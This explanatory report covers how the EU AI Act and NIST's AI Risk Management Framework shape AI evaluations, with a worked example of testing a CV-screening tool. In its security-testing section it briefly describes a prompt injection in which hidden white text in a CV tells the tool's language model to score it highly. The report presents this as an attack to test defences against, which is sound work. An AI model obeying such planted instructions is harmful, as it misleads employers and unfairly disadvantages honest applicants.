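# How the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework shape AI evaluations

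## What the two frameworks are and when their rules apply

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a law that regulates AI according to the risk it poses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) as guidance on managing AI risk. Both affect how organisations carry out AI evaluations. An evaluation is a planned test that yields evidence about what an AI model or system can do, tends to do or causes.

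Only the AI Act is legally binding. A company may be fined for skipping a test the Act requires, but NIST does not penalize companies for ignoring the AI RMF.

Articles 99 and 101 of the Act set the fines. Their current text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company that breaches its duties as the provider of a high-risk system faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any firm with turnover above €500 million. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to the same amount if the breach was intentional or negligent. The listed breaches include refusing the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate. The Act covers any provider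 that places a system or model on the EU market, including those based outside the EU, such as American and Chinese developers.

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to produce the AI RMF. NIST held three workshops, took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and published version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary, open to organisations of any size and not specific to any sector or use. It sets no pass marks and does not require organisations to file anything.

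### Basic terms

An AI model is the trained component, such as a large language model, and an AI system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses a system professionally. A bank that uses a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and the software company that developed the tool and sold it to the bank is the provider. If the tool runs on another firm's language model, that firm is also a provider, with separate duties for the model.

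The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. Article 3 of the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

The same article defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An evaluation usually provides evidence about only part of this. For example, a test may show that a model can write working malware, but not how many people would use it to do so or how much damage they would cause.

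### The AI Act's two tracks

The first track covers high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking or remote biometric identification. A system is also high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU rules, or a safety component of one. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this alone for most Annex III uses, but an outside body checks some systems.

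The second track covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks competently and which other companies can build into many systems. Their providers must keep technical documentation that covers how they tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Most open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties.

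Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

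The Act sorts models into this class with a number. It presumes that a model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need

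6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line.

The 10^25 threshold is only a rough proxy for capability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record, so the definition changes as models improve, but the threshold does not. An old model can exceed the threshold and be far behind the frontier, and an efficiently trained new one could reach the frontier while staying below the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it is responsible for amending the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

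The two tracks call for different kinds of evaluation. The provider of a high-risk system can test how well the system serves its intended purpose and whom it might harm. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, so evaluators have to look for dangerous capabilities and tendencies across uses that nobody has specified yet. One product can involve both tracks, such as a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

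### The four functions of the AI RMF

NIST makes no comparable division. The AI RMF speaks of AI systems in general, has no legal category of high-risk use and sets no computing threshold. Its core consists of four functions:

- **Govern:** an organisation sets the policies, responsibilities and culture through which it handles AI risk.
- **Map:** it establishes the context in which a system will operate and identifies the risks that could arise there.
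- **Measure:** it analyses, tests and tracks those risks, which makes this the function where evaluation mainly belongs.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks to treat first, and then acts on them and keeps watch.

Govern applies to everything an organisation does about AI risk. The other three apply to particular systems at particular stages of their life.

### What applies now

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages, and the EU changed the schedule in 2026. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus on AI, in November 2025. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a text on 7 May 2026 after one failed attempt. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July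 2026, six days before the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III would have begun to apply.

The legislators explained in the preamble that the technical standards showing providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise providers. They thought that keeping the original start date would have raised costs more than was justified.

The table shows the position in December 2026. It combines the amended dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

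| Date | What starts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST publishes AI RMF 1.0 | Voluntary; under revision |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on certain AI practices | Applies |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | Applies to models marketed from that date |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's power to enforce those duties | Applies |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Applies |
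| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose duties for models marketed before 2 August 2025 | Not yet |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) | Not yet |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) | Not yet |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Not yet |

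General-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 must comply with the AI Act by August 2027, but a high-risk system already on the market when its rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly or it is meant for public authorities. If the provider lawfully sold one unit of an exempt system before that date, it can keep selling identical units. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without the tests that a rival launched in January 2028 would need. How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant change, since providers tend to update AI software frequently.

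The omnibus also narrowed the high-risk class. A component that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health, safety or property. AI in machinery moves largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028.

By contrast, the omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models largely unchanged. Linklaters notes that the Commission's original proposal foresaw no material change to them. Until December 2027, anything providers of high-risk systems do about testing is preparation for rules that do not yet bind them, so only providers of general-purpose models can be changing their testing in response to a duty already in force.

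The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 fall outside both tracks, but they also create a need for testing. They cover purpose-built "nudifier" apps, and they also prohibit a provider from marketing a general image generator if prohibited images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the generator lacks adequate safeguards. Under the EU regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" such output, which is hard to demonstrate without an evaluation. Testing for child sexual abuse material could itself break the law. The preamble lists red-teaming (adversarial testing) to check compliance among the legitimate uses, but makes this depend on the defences available under each country's law.

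NIST has announced that it is revising the AI RMF. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these three subjects is a method of measurement, so the advice on testing could stay mostly the same. The advice on bias is the most likely to change, because version 1.0 lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

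### Three routes to showing compliance

The AI Act states its requirements in broad terms. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art" but names no benchmarks. Providers therefore need a way to show that their own tests are good enough. For general-purpose models, Articles 40, 53(4) and 55(2) offer three ways to do this.

The strongest is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the EU then cites in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must start by assuming that the model or system meets the Act's requirements. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so if a standard covers accuracy but not cybersecurity, the provider still has to prove the cybersecurity part in some other way. If the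 standards bodies fail to deliver a standard, the Commission can under certain conditions write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

The second route is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which is voluntary and turns the Act's duties for these models into specific commitments. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most providers of the most advanced models have taken this route.

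Providers that use neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and submit them to the Commission for assessment. These providers have the most freedom in designing tests, but they also have the least certainty that the Commission will accept the result.

Signing the Code does not in itself establish compliance, though the Code is often mistaken for a safe harbour. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers may rely on codes to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Recital 41 of the omnibus describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The omnibus also abolished the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, leaving only a published assessment of whether the code is adequate.

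A signatory can cite its adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still conclude that a particular evaluation fell short of Article 55. Even then, signing has some value, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Similarly, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that following the Code's copyright chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which is for the courts to interpret.

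The Code covers only general-purpose models, so providers of high-risk systems cannot use it to show compliance. They can follow harmonised standards or common specifications, or make their own case that they meet the requirements. Under Article 43, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's copy, a provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must generally bring in an outside body. The standards are late, and if they are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has issued no common specifications, providers of new biometric systems will not be able to assess their own systems.

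Guidance ranks below all of these. The Commission publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act, and a prudent provider will follow them, but only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation. The AI RMF has no formal standing in EU law. A developer could present tests that follow NIST's guidance as part of its "alternative adequate means", but the Commission would assess them with no presumption in the developer's favour.

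## Testing and documenting a high-risk system under the AI Act

Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that reads job applicants' CVs and decides which ones a recruiter will see. The company and its figures are invented. The tool would be a high-risk AI system because recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, and the company would be its provider. If the company launches the tool once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, it must first test the tool, document the tests and complete a conformity assessment.

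The European Commission publishes the amended Act online, with a page for each provision. The pages that matter most for testing are *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 10* on data, *Article 13* on instructions for users, *Article 15* on accuracy and security, and *Annex IV* on the technical documentation.

### Fixing a threshold before the test

The provider starts with Article 9, which Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* called the key risk management provision when the Act was still a proposal. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimate how serious they are, considering foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The obvious risk with a CV-screening tool is that it rejects people who could do the job, perhaps more often in some groups than in others. A foreseeable misuse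 is an employer using a tool designed for hiring accountants to hire nurses.

The provider must then reduce these risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". Testing helps the provider choose the right measures and check whether they worked. Under Article 9, the provider must test the tool before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

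The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". The term could mean any limit on a rate, such as a requirement that the tool find at least 90 per cent of qualified applicants. On a stricter reading, the threshold must also allow for luck in the choice of test cases. A tool whose true rate is only 89 per cent would still score 90 per cent or more in about one in six tests with 1,000 qualified applicants each, and in more than four in ten tests with 100 each.

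The company in the example takes the stricter reading. Its metric is recall, the share of qualified applicants in the test whom the tool puts forward. Before testing, it writes down that the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for recall must be at least 0.90. (If the company repeated the test many times with new random samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals it calculated would contain the tool's true recall.)

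Besides measuring recall, the company needs a limit on how many unqualified applicants get through, because a tool that put every applicant forward would have a recall of 1.0.

### Choosing the test data

Under Article 10, the test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting in which customers will use the tool. For example, CVs from large firms in Paris would be a poor test of a tool meant for small firms in Poland.

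Somebody also has to decide which applicants in the test are qualified. The cheapest method is to use an employer's old hiring decisions, but the test then measures how well the tool agrees with past recruiters, including any prejudices they had. A better but more expensive method is to have several trained recruiters assess each CV independently, without seeing the tool's output. Article 10 does not require either method, but it requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure.

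The Act separates the data for the final test from the data for tuning the system. In Osborne Clarke's copy, Article 3 defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" that confirms the system's expected performance before sale. Validation data are for adjusting the system during development. If the company adjusts its tool after seeing the test results and retests it on the same CVs, the second test is not independent.

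The provider must also examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. To find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants, the provider needs to know which applicants are disabled. That is health data, one of the "special categories" that EU data protection law allows companies to process only in limited circumstances.

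Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the omnibus, moved the permission to use such data for bias testing from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The company may use the data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be sufficient. It must pseudonymise the data, restrict and log access to them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. According to the preamble, the permission already applies, so that providers can prepare for the high-risk rules. The omnibus also lets deployers use such data to look for bias, on the same conditions.

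These safeguards protect applicants but make the test harder to repeat. Article 4a bars other parties from accessing the data, so an outside evaluator would probably have to rely on the company's own results. Once the company deletes the data, it cannot rerun the test either.

### A pass overall

The company collects CVs from 1,000 qualified applicants, and the tool puts forward 920 of them. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval for a proportion p in a sample of n is

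p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here gives

0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/1,000) = 0.92 ± 0.017,

or about 0.903 to 0.937. The lower end is above 0.90, so the tool passes.

The tool passed by a thin margin, since this formula requires at least 918 successes. The Wilson interval, another standard method, gives about 0.902 to 0.935 for the same result and requires at least 919. With 918 successes, whether the tool passed would have depended on the formula. The Act does not prescribe one, so the company should choose a formula in advance, along with the threshold.

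The interval accounts only for sampling error. It does not cover mistakes by the recruiters who judged which applicants were qualified, and it is a poor guide to recall at an employer whose applicants differ from those in the test.

### An inconclusive result for a subgroup

Of the 1,000 qualified applicants, 100 had reported a disability, and the tool put forward 88 of them, a recall of 0.88. The same formula gives an interval of about 0.82 to 0.94, so the tool's true recall for disabled applicants could be above 0.90 or well below it.

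The tool found 832 of the other 900 applicants (92.4 per cent), a rate 4.4 percentage points higher than for disabled applicants. The 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from about 2 points in disabled applicants' favour to 11 points against them, so the data are compatible both with no gap and with a gap of 11 points, which would be serious.

Article 9 requires thresholds to be defined in advance, so the company can't resolve the problem by deciding, after seeing the result, that 0.80 is good enough for subgroups, even though the lower end of the interval is 0.82. It should have set a subgroup threshold, and a minimum sample for each subgroup, before the test.

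The company could test a larger sample, but the size it needs depends on the tool's true recall for disabled applicants, which it does not know. If the true recall is 0.95, about 150 qualified disabled applicants would give it a four-in-five chance of passing at 0.90. If the true recall is 0.92, it would need about 1,500. If disabled applicants make up a tenth of qualified applicants, as in the first test, the company would have to collect about 15,000 qualified applicants in all to reach that number, unless it sought out disabled applicants specifically.

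Article 10 requires the provider to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The company should therefore record the subgroup result as inconclusive and explain how it will get more data. It should also read the 12 CVs that the tool wrongly rejected. Many of them may contain career breaks that the tool penalizes. If the company changes the tool based on those CVs, it needs new ones for the next test, because it has used these for tuning.

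The Act does not specify whether the company may sell the tool before the larger test is finished. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and the company must judge this before the sale. The company could reduce the risk by having a recruiter read every CV with a career break before the tool rejects it, or by restricting the tool to uses for which it has better evidence. A cautious provider would wait for the larger test, because the first one cannot rule out a large disadvantage for disabled applicants.

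Testing more groups creates a different statistical problem. If a company calculates a separate 95 per cent interval for each of 20 non-overlapping groups, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one interval will miss its group's true recall. Some apparent disparities will be due to chance, so the company needs a plan for following up any it finds.

Recall is also only one way to check for discrimination. Suppose 50 per cent of applicants in one group are qualified and 30 per cent in another. If the tool has a recall of 0.92 for both groups and never puts forward an unqualified applicant, it will put forward 46 per cent of the first group and about 28 per cent of the second. The groups' selection rates therefore differ greatly even though recall is the same. Annex IV requires the provider to describe its metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts" but does not say which to use.

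### Testing robustness and security

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Robustness means that the system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies. To test this, the company could convert its test CVs to other file formats, add common spelling mistakes and count how many decisions change.

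Security testing has to cover attempts to manipulate the tool. The threats listed in Article 15 include inputs designed to make a model err and attacks that corrupt training data. An applicant might use white text on a white page to hide an instruction telling the tool's language model to give the CV a high score. The company can plant such instructions in CVs from unqualified applicants and measure how often they work. Under the omnibus, systems covered by the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet that law's essential requirements and their declaration of conformity covers those in Article 15.

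Tools that keep learning after sale must also be checked for feedback loops, which Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible. If the company's tool learned from recruiters' decisions, it would receive data on what happened to the applicants it recommended, but not on whether those it rejected were any good. Further training could then reinforce its mistakes.

### Trying the tool on real applicants

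Testing on archived CVs shows how the tool would have treated past applicants. The company can also run a trial with an employer before launch to see how the tool works with current applicants and with recruiters who may ignore or over-trust it. The Act mostly doesn't regulate research and testing before sale, but it does regulate tests in real-world conditions.

*Article 60*, reproduced as amended on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the conditions for the trial. The company must write a plan covering the trial's objectives, methods, scope and monitoring, and get approval from the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the trial counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The company must also register the trial in an EU database. The trial can last up to six months, and the company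 can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority.

Participants must give informed consent beforehand, and *Article 61* requires this consent to be "freely-given". That may be difficult in recruitment, because an applicant who wants the job may fear that refusing will count against her. The employer could reduce the pressure by offering an equally good way to apply without the tool, but applicants who choose that option may differ from those who accept the tool, which would make the trial's results less representative.

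Measuring recall in a live trial also takes extra work, because recruiters who read only the CVs that the tool puts forward can't tell how many qualified people it rejected. They would have to assess all the CVs, or a random sample of the rejected ones, without knowing what the tool had decided. The trial could then supply some of the missing evidence about disabled applicants.

### What goes into the file

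Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives the authorities clear information to assess it. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The table shows what the company might enter.

| Annex IV item | Entry for the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose and version (point 1) | Screens CVs for accounting jobs; version 1.0 |
| Test procedures and data (point 2) | Where the CVs came from, who decided which applicants were qualified, and how |
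| Metrics (points 2 and 4) | Recall and the share of unqualified applicants put forward, with reasons for choosing them |
| Test logs and reports (point 2) | Logs and reports of all tests, with the reports dated and signed by the people responsible |
| Capabilities and limitations (point 3) | 920 of 1,000 qualified applicants found overall; 88 of 100 disabled applicants found, which is inconclusive |
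| Risk management (point 5) | The 0.90 threshold, when the company set it, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable |
| Standards (point 7) | The harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, how the company met the requirements without them |
| Monitoring after sale (point 9) | How the company will measure performance at its customers |

Annex IV requires "all test reports", so a company cannot lawfully run a test five times and file only the best result. The dates on the reports can help an inspector see whether the company set the threshold before it ran the test, but they are weak proof because the company writes and keeps the documents itself. It could strengthen the evidence by giving its test plan to an outside body in advance, but the Act does not require that.

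Annex IV also does not require a margin of error, so a company could report only that its tool found 88 per cent of disabled applicants. An inspector could calculate the margin from the sample size. Annex IV does not expressly require the sample size either, but it does require the test data's "main characteristics", which should include the number of cases.

Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may provide this information on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. The form's design will partly determine how much statistical detail these companies report.

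Customers receive less than the authorities. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the level of accuracy that the provider found in testing and that customers can expect, along with the metrics and any known circumstances that could change it. A useful entry for the tool would be:

> In a test on accounting jobs, the tool put forward 92 per cent of 1,000 qualified applicants (95 per cent interval: 90 to 94). The test included only 100 qualified applicants with a disability, too few to show whether the tool works as well for them.

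The second sentence may be optional. The technical documentation must cover accuracy for particular groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, but the instructions have to include it only "when appropriate". A provider would have a weak argument here for omitting an inconclusive figure on the grounds that it would confuse customers, because an employer faces legal risk if the tool discriminates, and the employer could run its own checks if it knew about the gap. Article 13 does not give applicants a right to see the figures.

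### Who checks the tests

Nobody outside the company has to check this tool's tests before launch. Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment tools, follow a procedure called internal control, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the annex from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the steps. The company checks its own quality management system and examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that it developed the tool as the documentation describes.

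The authorities can examine the file later. A national authority normally does this, but the omnibus gives the job to the AI Office if the same company or group made both the tool and the general-purpose model inside it. A recruitment product from a large language model developer would therefore usually come under the AI Office.

The Commission can extend mandatory outside checks to recruitment and the other self-assessed uses without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether the outside bodies have enough capacity. It will have little evidence on the first until the rules have applied for some time.

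### Monitoring after the sale

A test before launch cannot show how the tool will perform two years later, when employers have changed their job requirements and applicants have learned how to write for it. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to monitor performance after the sale. *CHAPTER IX*, a guide to this part of the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces a recital that calls monitoring key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning.

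The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the company has to write it before launch. The Commission was going to impose a standard template, but under the omnibus it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers three months to use the template before the rules for recruitment tools apply.

A good plan would have to deal with the same blind spot as the live trial, that recruiters rarely see rejected applicants. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to an employer and the tool puts forward 3,000, of whom 1,260 prove to be qualified. A recruiter then reads a random 700 of the 7,000 rejected CVs and finds 14 qualified applicants, which suggests about 140 among all the rejected. Estimated recall is

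1,260/(1,260 + 140) = 0.90.

With only 14 cases in the sample, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.95. The company could not tell from this sample whether the tool still met its threshold, but would notice a large drop in recall.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. Under Article 3, these include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the company found through monitoring that the tool was unlawfully rejecting disabled applicants, it might have to report this.

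An update requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. Replacing the language model inside the tool could easily qualify, since the old results may not hold for the new model. If another firm supplies that model, the omnibus requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply. The company would benefit from including advance notice of model updates in the agreement. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in the original documentation do not require a new assessment.

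### Whether the Act should have set pass marks

The company chose recall as its metric and set the threshold at 0.90, but the Act would not have stopped it from choosing another metric or proposing 0.80. A competitor could require 0.95. Each company would have to explain why its metric suits the tool and judge its own remaining risk acceptable, and the Act gives no figure that an authority could use to check either decision.

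There are good reasons not to set numerical pass marks in the law. High-risk systems range from exam marking to border control, and the relative harm of different errors varies greatly among them. A recruiter can discard an unsuitable CV in a minute, so a recruitment tool should let some weak applicants through to avoid missing good ones. A system that flags exam cheats should miss some of them to avoid false accusations, which can do serious harm. One pass mark could not suit both systems, and legislators would have had little basis for choosing a separate one for every use.

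The numbers would also become outdated. A pass mark that was demanding in 2024 could now be low enough for poor products to meet. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, another page of the firm's guide, providers should meet a level of accuracy that reflects the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the expected level can rise as systems improve, without an amendment. A fixed metric can also distort development, because companies have an incentive to improve the number even if qualities it doesn't measure get worse.

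Critics can reply that the provider now chooses the tests, scores them and decides whether the results are good enough. Commercial pressure encourages providers to set a low threshold, and rejected applicants, who suffer much of the resulting harm, have no say in it. Employers also cannot easily compare two tools if one company reports recall and the other reports the share of decisions that were correct.

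Vague terms also make the law harder to follow and enforce. aai-institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define these three terms. An authority could fine a company for missing a level of accuracy that nobody had specified. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* treats "appropriate" and "state of the art" as the Act's standards for a provider's controls, and experts can reasonably disagree about both.

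*Article 15*, a checklist by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has documented its error rates and completed robustness tests, from judgements that depend on context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use. An official can make the yes-or-no checks quickly, but needs knowledge of recruitment, statistics and rival products to decide whether a threshold of 0.90 is high enough. An overstretched authority may therefore check that the documents exist without assessing whether the threshold is adequate. In the preamble to the omnibus, the legislators warn of a related danger of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states if standards and guidance do not arrive in time.

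Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no deadline and does not oblige providers to use the results.

The case for flexibility is convincing for thresholds but much weaker for the statistical method. The right recall for a CV-screening tool depends on the job and on how much harm each kind of error does. But in every use the Act covers, a rate from 100 cases is less certain than one from 1,000. The EU could require all providers to report sample sizes and confidence intervals, set a minimum sample for each group they examine, and date their thresholds in a way that outsiders can verify, while still letting them choose the thresholds. Such rules would have forced the company to plan for a larger sample of disabled applicants before the test, although they would not have settled whether 0.90 was high enough. The harmonised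 standards still in preparation could include these rules without a change to the Act.

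## Technical standards that specify how to test

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but an engineer cannot design a test from that word alone. A technical standard can supply the missing steps. For the CV-screening tool, a standard could list the metrics that suit systems for selecting people and require the company to justify its choice of recall. It could also set a minimum number of test cases for each group, specify the formula for the confidence interval and list what the test report must contain. An employer could then compare results from two companies that followed the standard, even if one aimed for a recall of 0.90 and the other for 0.95.

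The main standards planned for the AI Act apply across sectors, so they are more likely to specify procedures than pass marks.

### The European drafts

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the AI Act's harmonised standards. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts them. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and cites it in the Official Journal only if the review is positive. Until a standard is cited, following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

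The table lists the documents that matter most for testing. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Document | Article of the Act | Open questions about the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | How to set thresholds before a test and judge the remaining risk |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | How to show that the test CVs are representative, and what to record about their origin |
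| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | Which groups to compare, and on which measures |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | How to choose and report metrics, and which input errors to try |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Which attacks to simulate, and how to record the results |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Who approves test procedures, how often to run them and which records to keep |

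The last column shows what the Act leaves for each standard to settle, not how the drafts settle it. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ongoing projects are confidential, and anyone who wants details has to ask a national standards body.

Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has clearly completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first AI Act standard to reach either stage.

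CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard to Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for testing a system before, during and after development. If the CV-screening company follows EN 18286, the authorities must start by assuming that it manages its tests properly. This assumption doesn't cover whether the tool is accurate or whether 100 disabled applicants were enough to test it on, which the standards on accuracy, datasets and bias address.

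### Why the standards were late

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The Act kept changing while JTC 21 worked on the standards, and its final text appeared in July 2024, nine months before the deadline. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the Commission issued a new request in the second quarter of 2025, with a deadline of August 2026.

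That was the month the high-risk rules were due to start. Even if JTC 21 had met the new deadline, the Commission would have had no time to review the standards and companies no time to apply them. The Council's timeline projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so the standards were likely to arrive after the rules they were meant to explain.

The subject matter probably slowed the work too. Standards committees have long experience with properties such as electrical insulation, which engineers measure in agreed units, but much less with discrimination, where experts disagree about what to measure.

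In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards when JTC 21 met in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November. That same week, the Commission proposed the omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules.

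The Commission wanted the start of the rules to depend on when standards and other support became available, with December 2027 as the latest date for the uses in Annex III. The final law makes that the fixed start date for those uses, so the rules will start even if standards are missing.

EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. At that pace, a standard finished in December 2026 would be cited around March 2027, about eight months before the rules for recruitment tools apply. That margin is workable, but JTC 21 has missed its deadlines before, and the Commission may need longer to review a standard on bias than one on quality management.

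Makers of regulated products face a longer wait. In recital 21 of the omnibus, the European Union tells the Commission to request standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices. These standards must build on AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal, so JTC 21's delays could delay them too.

### International standards

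The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already have AI standards. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that a company has the required processes and follows them, but the certificate does not show that any particular product is accurate.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers how to test AI systems. Its overview part applies the established ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI, and other parts cover verification and validation, red teaming, and systems that generate text. An evaluator can use these methods when designing a test for the AI Act and cite them in the test report.

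Neither gives a presumption of conformity, because Article 40 reserves it for harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, but the Commission must still assess it against the Act and cite it.

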